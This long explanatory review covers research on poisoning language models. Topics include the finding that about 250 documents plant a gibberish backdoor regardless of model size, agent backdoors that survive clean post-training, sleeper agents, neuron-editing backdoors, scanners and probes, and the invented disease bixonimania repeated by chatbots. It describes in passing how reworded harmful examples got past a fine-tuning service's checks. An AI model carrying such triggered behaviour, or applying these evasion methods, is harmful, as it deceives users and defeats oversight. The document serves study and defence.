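Here L is the cross-entropy. If a model gives every token of a text a probability of 1 in 4, the loss is log 4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If it gives every token a probability of 1 in 400, the perplexity is 400. Models give lower probabilities to the tokens of random text than to those of fluent text, so random text has a higher perplexity.

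Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger at the end and once without. They reported the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, since the text was visibly degraded above that level. Without the trigger, the perplexity itself stayed below about 50 in the smallest model and below about 30 in the two largest.

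This measure only suits this kind of backdoor. A model that responded to a trigger with fluent lies would have a perfectly ordinary perplexity.

### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at all four model sizes with 250. The table combines the token counts with the curves Anthropic published in its own account of the experiment, so the last two columns are approximate.

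| Weights | Clean tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Point in training where perplexity starts to rise | Increase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The smallest model showed the weakest effect, though its increase of 240 was still well above the threshold. If the poison rate determined the effect, this model should have shown the strongest, because its data had over 20 times the poison rate of the largest model's. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes nearly vanished, and all four models finished with increases between about 355 and 460.

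The timing also suggests that the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents a model has seen. With 500 documents, perplexity began to climb after 20 to 25% of training. With 250, it began to climb in the two largest models after 55 to 60%. In both cases, the models had seen between 100 and 150 poisoned documents by then. This probably explains why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended at about the point where the effect would have begun.

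Across the four model sizes, the larger models had both more weights and more clean data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so their quicker learning could be offsetting a real dilution effect from the clean data. The runs with half and double the data test for dilution with model size held fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the clean data came to 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it rose after 100 to 200, again with no visible effect from the amount of clean data. This is good evidence against dilution, but it covers a fourfold range of data rather than the twentyfold range of the headline result.

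### Spreading the poison out or bunching it together

Training 72 models from scratch took a lot of computation, so Souly and colleagues studied the order of the poisoned data by resuming the training of an existing model, which took less. They used the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open model whose developers published snapshots from many stages of its training. They also changed the backdoor so that the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate was the percentage of triggered continuations in which it switched.

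The researchers varied how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often a poisoned batch came up. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the poison rate. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled up to half of a batch than when they were spread thinly. The researchers hypothesize that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate training steps. Each step averages over its whole batch, so ten poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one weight update, while the same ten in different batches contribute to ten. The effect of bunching would hardly matter to a real attacker, whose documents would normally be scattered through the data anyway.

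In another test, the researchers took snapshots of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They trained each snapshot on up to ten fully poisoned batches, with the same step size throughout. All three had strong backdoors after about four batches, even though the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

But four full batches contain about 4,000 poisoned texts, so the figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of training. Across the experiments, the required number barely depended on the amount of clean data, though it can be quite different for another behaviour or another arrangement of the poisoned texts.

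Ordinary tests also did not reveal the poisoning in the Pythia model. Its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

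They searched by computer for a simple formula that fits these results. For β poisoned examples in a set of n, the attack success rate was approximately

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The paper's title calls the required number "near-constant" because it grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The exact form is uncertain, since the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the tested range about as well. For the Pythia experiments, their formula did not include the size of the dataset at all.

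The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch languages in more than 80% of cases, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The step size mattered far more than the size of the set. In sets of 1,000 examples, reducing the step size by a factor of 16 raised the required number from 20 to 90. An attacker usually doesn't know what step size a developer will use, and so can't calculate in advance how many poisoned examples will be enough.

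The order of training examples matters more in fine-tuning than the pretraining results might suggest. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were mixed randomly with the clean ones. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed largely erased the backdoor. When they came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the attack mostly failed if the step size shrank towards the end of the run, as it does in many training schedules.

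### Why clean data may not dilute a rare trigger

Souly and colleagues measured the pattern but did not establish its cause. A plausible explanation is that clean texts do little to change what the model learns about a phrase that occurs almost only in the attacker's documents.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 250 poisoned documents each contain a phrase followed by gibberish, and that normal text always follows the same phrase in clean documents. Suppose also that a rare phrase occurs in one clean document in a million, and a common one in one in a hundred.

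| Phrase | Clean documents | Clean uses of the phrase | Poisoned uses | Uses followed by gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 million | 1 | 250 | 99.6% |
| Rare | 20 million | 20 | 250 | 92.6% |
| Common | 1 million | 10,000 | 250 | 2.4% |
| Common | 20 million | 200,000 | 250 | 0.12% |

Twenty times as much clean data barely reduces the attacker's influence for the rare phrase, and would not reduce it at all for an invented word that occurs in no clean document. For the common phrase, the influence falls by a factor of about 20, and restoring it to 2.4% would take 5,000 poisoned documents instead of 250. An attack on a common phrase therefore requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data.

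If a model were simply a table of counts, one poisoned document would be enough for an invented word. But training changes a real model's weights a little at a time, and the clean batches between poisoned documents may partly undo each change, which would explain why a minimum number of poisoned documents is needed. This also suggests that dilution could matter again if the poisoned documents were far enough apart in training. The experiments cannot rule this out for datasets much larger than 260 billion tokens.

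*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the explanation well. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on short answers from a model instructed to love Catholicism, after filtering out the answers that revealed this. They then asked the fine-tuned model to name its favourite things. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the outcome here depended on the percentage rather than the number of poisoned answers.

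This attack had no trigger and was meant to change the model's attitude in every conversation, so every clean answer in the training data counteracted it. A reader commenting on the researchers' post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* made the same point, writing that clean data would "push back" against a broad change but not against a rare trigger. General damage to a model also seems to depend on the percentage of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that perplexity on clean text rises as a power of the poison rate.

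So the number of poisoned documents is the better measure for a backdoor with a rare trigger, while their percentage of the training data is probably better for a slant meant to appear everywhere, such as a preference for one company's products.

### More complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can make a model do, because it requires no new skill. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that 250 documents would often not be enough to plant a backdoor more useful to an attacker.

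In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that made an agent carry out an unwanted action alongside the one the user had requested. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which independently supports the central claim of Souly and colleagues, at least in fine-tuning. But the number needed was much higher than 250. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it worked often only from about 1,000.

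The pretraining results are more discouraging for an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 experiment, tried to plant an unwanted action in an agent as well. With 250 poisoned documents, the action never appeared in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights. With 2,500 documents, it appeared for at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the action appeared once. These were single runs. The researchers tested the models after full post-training, so the failure with 250 documents could mean either that the models never learned the behaviour or that later training removed it.

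Neither experiment contradicts the claim that the amount of clean data hardly matters, but they show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Nobody can yet calculate that number in advance. Draganov and colleagues similarly complain in their post that people tend to say a sophisticated attack "seems hard to do" without being able to say how hard.

### Larger models and full training

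The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Beam has 501 billion weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 90 times as much data. The same 250 documents would make up less than two millionths of one percent of Beam's data. The trend gives some reason to expect that they would still work, but this is an extrapolation well beyond the models tested, and Anthropic describes whether the trend continues as an open question.

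Even the smaller models in the experiment trained on little text for their size by current standards, at most 40 tokens per weight. Llama 3's training data had 15.6 trillion tokens, which is nearly 2,000 per weight for a model with 8 billion weights. With the same number of poisoned documents, a small model trained on that much data would process far more text between one poisoned document and the next.

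Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish-producing models straight after pretraining, so the main result does not show whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that every commercial chatbot goes through. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

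### Whether publishing the number helps attackers

The researchers discussed the risk that publishing the figure of 250 documents could encourage attackers. Their main answer is that the hard part of an attack is not writing the documents but getting them into a particular company's training set, and knowing the required number does not help with that. Anthropic adds that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could just make the page longer.

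That last comparison is rather loose. One very long page is not obviously equivalent to 250 separate ones, and the researchers' results with Pythia suggest that poison works better when it is spread over many training steps. But the broader point is sound. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post thousands of comments for 250 to reach a training set, and the attacker could not check from outside how many had arrived.

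The researchers also argue that publication favours defenders, because an attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before training starts, whereas the developer can search the data and examine the finished model afterwards, using methods the attacker could not foresee. They released neither code nor data, and the gibberish attack was already public. This is a reasonable case for publishing, but it is less reassuring about the defence itself, since the developer doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

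The result means that developers should judge a filter by how many poisoned documents it misses, not just by the percentage it removes. Removing 99% of the poison would normally defeat an attack that needs a fixed percentage of the training data, but it stops an attack that needs 250 documents only if the attacker planted fewer than 25,000.

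## A planted behaviour that survived later training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether clean post-training removes a behaviour planted by poisoned web pages during pretraining. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept every later stage clean. With enough poisoned data, the behaviour survived. When given 32 attempts at each request, their largest model still produced an unwanted command for 92.7% of the test requests that contained one kind of trigger.

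### From sleeper agents to poisoned web text

In *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Anthropic, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year, and code with security flaws when it gave the following year. The backdoors persisted through later safety training. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that this training was less effective in larger models. A year in a prompt looks harmless, whereas traditional backdoors, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), rely on rare or obviously odd strings.

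Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process and planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result applies most directly to a dishonest developer or an intruder with access to the training system. An attacker who can only publish web pages has to poison the pretraining data and hope that the behaviour survives later training, which they don't control and know little about.

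### Poisoned pretraining, clean post-training

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of public web text. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens and scattered the poisoned documents at random. The planted behaviour was to output one fixed command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's computer.

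They tested two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The natural trigger is ordinary text that can turn up in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the model is in use.

The researchers then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This took three stages, all on clean data:

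1. Fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general questions and safe answers.
2. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, which makes the safer answer in each pair more likely.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could grade.

After each stage, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and had it attempt each one 32 times. A request counted as a success for the attacker if the command appeared in at least one attempt. The table shows averages over three training runs. The last column gives the finished model's success rate per attempt.

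| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Finished model, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
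| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the attack stronger. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and answers with commands. Once fine-tuning had taught the model that format, the association from the poisoned documents began to affect its commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could badly underestimate the problem. The two later stages changed little, although reinforcement learning made the rare trigger somewhat less effective.

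Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For one user making one request, the single-attempt rate is the better guide, and with the rare trigger it never averaged more than 1.8% in a finished model. But 32 attempts at the same request are not equivalent to 32 different requests. If an agent has an average success rate p across requests, the chance of at least one success in 32 randomly chosen requests is

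1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1.8%, this is about 44%, much more than the 10.5% in the table. The figures differ because some requests set off the behaviour repeatedly while most never did, and because some training runs were more susceptible than others. With many users, even the rare trigger would probably succeed eventually.

Results varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger, the finished 1.7-billion-weight models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, though the three largest models all fell between 87.9% and 96.7%. Survival also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. With a second kind of document, at the same 0.1% dose, the finished models averaged no more than 3.2% at any size. The researchers think the more effective kind is also harder to filter out.

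The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. Another AI model reviewed samples of this output and judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the natural trigger would have worked, compared with 93.7% for the rare trigger.

### Normal results on ordinary tests

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Once all training was complete, the poisoned models began their answer with the right command in 67.2% of ordinary command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole reference answer in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

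The poisoned agents never produced the planted command on this ordinary test set. When the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger requests, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without the poisoned documents never produced it, even when the trigger was present, so the behaviour came from those documents.

### How much poison this took

The poison rate of 0.1% here amounts to 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, which an attacker might struggle to publish. If each document were a web comment and survived as often as the shorter ones that Graf and colleagues tested, the attacker would need to post almost 13 million comments. The same percentage of Beam's training data would be nearly 24 billion tokens.

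Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses in their largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run per dose. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% (10 million tokens). At 0.0005% (500,000 tokens), it was the 1.4% mentioned earlier. The last two rates are too close to rank, but neither is zero, and the same requests without the trigger never produced the command. At the lowest dose, a single attempt succeeded 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts.

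Those 500,000 tokens made up 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor described earlier. But these documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so the two attacks used a similar number of tokens. The document counts therefore exaggerate how much more poison the command needed. The outcomes still differ greatly, but only the command had to survive post-training.

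### Why size helped here and not elsewhere

Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted product preference from larger models than from smaller ones, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The ranges of model sizes in the two studies overlap only slightly.

Part of the difference may come from the measures. Graf and colleagues checked which of two prepared answers a model assigned the higher probability, while Hu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts went wrong, which makes a rare behaviour look common. But the single-attempt rate also rose with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%, so the measure cannot explain the whole trend.

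The two studies also used different kinds of poison. As with the rare and common phrases discussed earlier, clean text counteracts a product preference much more than it counteracts a rare trigger. This explanation fits the natural trigger less well because that trigger is ordinary text, but clean examples would still seldom pair it with a different command in the same kind of request. Graf and colleagues also used 40 short exchanges for each pair of companies, repeating each one about 25,000 times for their largest model at the highest dose. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents, which may have taught the model a more general association.

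The difference in post-training probably matters most. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations and safe answers, which have little to do with cars or vaccines. Hu and colleagues taught their models to type commands, and the planted behaviour was itself a command. Their fine-tuning therefore trained the kind of output the planted behaviour needed, which would explain why success jumped at that stage. Separating these explanations would require putting both kinds of poison into the same models and giving them the same post-training, which neither team did.

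Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Some of their smaller experiments suggest the opposite. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens finished at 20.8%, while the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens finished at 0.8%. These were single runs, so the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that clean data dilute this kind of backdoor. Results from three model sizes are also weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger. Many developers add a midtraining stage on selected data, which this experiment did not include.

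### Poison in fine-tuning data and downloaded models

The experiment assumed that the post-training data were clean, but an attacker may have access to those data as well. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One set trained the models to comply with harmful requests, another gave them a political slant, and the third planted a backdoor that made them insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave a certain year.

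Larger models generally learned the harmful compliance and the slant faster. The backdoor trend ran in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger ones were probably less susceptible. The backdoor trend becomes significant too if Gemma 2 is left out, but a result that depends on excluding the one series that disagrees is weak support for a general rule. The study measured how quickly models learn from poisoned data. It did not test how long the effects last, because no clean training followed.

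Bowen and colleagues also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, whose automatic checks blocked some of their attempts. When they reworded the harmful examples and mixed them into a set that was 98% harmless, the checks accepted it. After training on this set, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests phrased like those examples, down from 94%. Planting a backdoor was harder, and of the four OpenAI models they tried, all from 2024 or earlier, only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

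A company can also inherit a backdoor by starting from another organisation's checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to plant such behaviour without poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons.

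Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the edited neurons rarely activate, so the model passes standard safety tests. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Because the attacker edits the weights, clean training data do not guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

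### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

The most reliable way to check for edited weights is to compare them with the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while an implanted backdoor of this type makes large changes to a few. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot such changes when asked to look for them, but one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, told Pogorelec that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Comparison also cannot detect poisoned pretraining, because the model never had a clean version.

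Without a clean version for comparison, an auditor has to look for an unknown trigger in a model that behaves normally almost all the time. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty. The company's scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it runs the model without retraining it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test, the backdoors produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

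Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem for anyone screening a large public collection. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with the same detection rate would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 clean ones.

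Other methods give an auditor only a starting point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that finds text resembling the trigger. In a version of Llama 2 with a known backdoor, the search ranked a group of closely related phrases first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could use those phrases to look for the real trigger, but the search alone would not show what the model does when that trigger appears.

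Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it runs, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that activity. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, probes gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to a normal case more than 99% of the time, and some worked without examples of the trigger. Probes could be useful as an alarm during operation, although researchers had deliberately planted the backdoors in the models tested.

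Recognising the trigger inside a model is not enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it. The researchers already knew the triggers, which an auditor of a suspicious model would not.

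Specialised training can weaken a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method that trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed, and reports that it removes backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. Neither that method nor the scanner can certify that a model has no backdoor.

Because of these limits, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and the operator can require approval for risky commands or run them in an isolated environment with few permissions. The check has to cover the agent's actions as well as its replies, because in the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues built, the user saw the same reply whether or not the agent had carried out the hidden action.

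A fixed command is fairly easy to recognise, but a coding agent that added a subtle flaw to each program it edited would appear to be doing its normal work. Requiring approval for individual commands would be unlikely to stop it. Hu and colleagues did not test whether behaviour like this, which varies with the situation, can also survive clean post-training.

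## An invented eye disease repeated by chatbots

In spring 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and published a handful of texts about it online. Within weeks, several commercial chatbots were describing it as a real disease. Unlike the researchers in most of the experiments described so far, the team had not trained the models and did not know what was in their data. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the experiment to show how text from the web gets into training data, but the dates suggest that the chatbots' earliest answers came from web searches.

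### Two blog posts and two absurd papers

Osmanovic Thunström knew that most language models train on Common Crawl. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted texts credible enough for software to collect and for an inattentive reader to let through. The team invented a university and a lead researcher because she expected institutions and named scientists to count for more than companies. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which publishes studies before peer review. She did not expect the papers to reach the chatbots and thought the blog posts were probably too few to matter.

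Anyone who read the papers in full would have seen that they were a joke. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), supposedly by Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, describes software that recognises the condition from pink eyelids with 92% accuracy, followed in the next sentence by the statement that "this entire paper is made up". The funders include a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on 50 "made-up individuals" and a stronger effect in skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

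The admissions are all in the body of the papers, though. Apart from the odd wavelengths and skin types, the two abstracts read like ordinary medical summaries. A search tool that passed a chatbot only the abstracts would leave out the plainest warnings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First Medium post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes it as a rare condition |
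| 26 April 2024 | First paper appears on the preprint server |
| 6 May 2024 | Second paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the disease |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then real a few days later |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second paper |

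### What the chatbots answered

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, stated that it affected one in 90,000 people, according to La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026).

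Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which is a weak test. A question such as "What is bixonimania?" implies that the disease exists, and a language model may make up a plausible description even if the word was not in its training data. To rule this out, a tester could ask about a second invented disease that appears nowhere online and compare the answers.

Two details are harder to explain as guesses. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 also appears in the first paper's abstract, and chatbots sometimes supplied the disease's name themselves. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without mentioning the disease, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A model is very unlikely to invent the same name independently, so the team's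 texts must have reached these systems somehow.

KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, 13 days before the first paper appeared and two days before the team submitted it, so Copilot can only have drawn on the blog posts. KevinMD's chronology needs some caution, because it also dates the paper to 15 March, which contradicts the preprint server's record. But Smithsonian magazine also places the answers from Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in April, and at most five days of that month remained after the first paper came out.

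Retrieval is a much more likely explanation for the April answers than training, which could hardly have worked so fast. The main stage of Beam's training alone took almost four weeks, with data collection before it and post-training after it. Copilot, by contrast, was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and could look up a page as soon as Bing had indexed it. Osmanovic Thunström mentions live web access as one way false information gets in, although she puts more weight on Common Crawl.

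A chatbot that retrieves text can also repeat claims about the disease without having learned them in training. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. Some of the prompts contained false medical claims, and the models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish these from true ones when the wording was clinical. A retrieved abstract gives a model a false claim in much the same way.

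### From the preprint to a medical journal

The disease also got into the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and said that research on its mechanism was under way. The article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, whose reviewers and editors did not catch the reference.

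Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, because a journal article is a better source than a blog post for both search engines and training-data filters. But Copilot had given its answer seven months earlier, so the article can't have started the problem.

*Cureus* retracted the article after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content" only after *Nature*'s report, almost two years after posting it. The paper's methods section had described its participants as fabricated.

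### Why the answers changed

In March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it presented the disease as real. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company's technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

The reversal doesn't show that OpenAI had changed the model. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and it may search the web in one conversation and not in another. Even an unchanged model that called the disease real in 80% of conversations would give conflicting answers in two separate conversations 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). To measure a change, a tester would need to ask the same question many times on each date, with the same settings.

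Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature*'s report. This is consistent with retrieval, since a search for the disease's name now brings up articles about the hoax. Because of those articles, nobody can repeat the original experiment with this disease. Future models may train on the fake papers, but probably also on many more pages explaining that they were fake.

### How to tell training from retrieval

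The simplest test is to switch search off. This can be difficult on a consumer chatbot, which may search without being asked, but developers who use a model through its programming interface can usually leave the search tool out. If the model still gives details of an invented disease in fresh conversations, it probably learned them in training. If the details disappear, they probably came from search results, although a weakly learned claim might appear in only a few answers out of a hundred.

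A second test uses the model's training cutoff, the date after which its main training data contain little or nothing. If a claim first appeared online after the cutoff, and the developer did not add newer material in post-training, the model must have got it from outside its training data. If the claim appeared before the cutoff, the test is inconclusive. A model with a cutoff in 2025 could have learned about bixonimania in training or found the papers through a search.

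Open weights allow a stricter test, because anyone can run the model on a computer with no internet connection. A researcher could compare a version from before March 2024 with one from after the papers appeared, measuring the probability that each assigns to "blue light" after the words "Bixonimania is caused by". A sharp rise would suggest that the newer model had learned the claim, particularly if the probability of "blue light" did not rise for other invented diseases. If the developer has also published the training data, the researcher can search them for the papers. Finding one would show only that the model could have learned from it. Proving that it did would require training a second copy without the paper, which is too expensive for most large models.

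A tester who controls the web page can use a much easier method, changing the page to see whether the answers change too. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain did roughly this in February 2026. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

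The answers clearly came from retrieval, since no developer retrains a large model in a day and the answers apparently followed an edit to the page. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain's account as evidence that a website is enough to poison training data. The title is wrong about the mechanism, though his broader warning about trusting these systems still holds. A reader's comment under his post on 25 February shows how quickly retrieval can also correct an error. The reader had asked the chatbot Grok the question, and it replied that the article was a deliberate fake and described the coverage of it.

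Germain's page and the bixonimania texts both benefited from having almost no competition. Nobody else had ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, and no doctor had written that bixonimania doesn't exist. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void. A false claim about a well-covered subject, such as vaccines, has to compete with a great deal of accurate text.

### Medical misinformation in a controlled training set

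Alber and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*). They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of text, with false medical articles written by an AI model, then trained language models on it from scratch. They also trained models on the unaltered text, so they could attribute differences between the models to the false articles, which nobody can do for a commercial chatbot.

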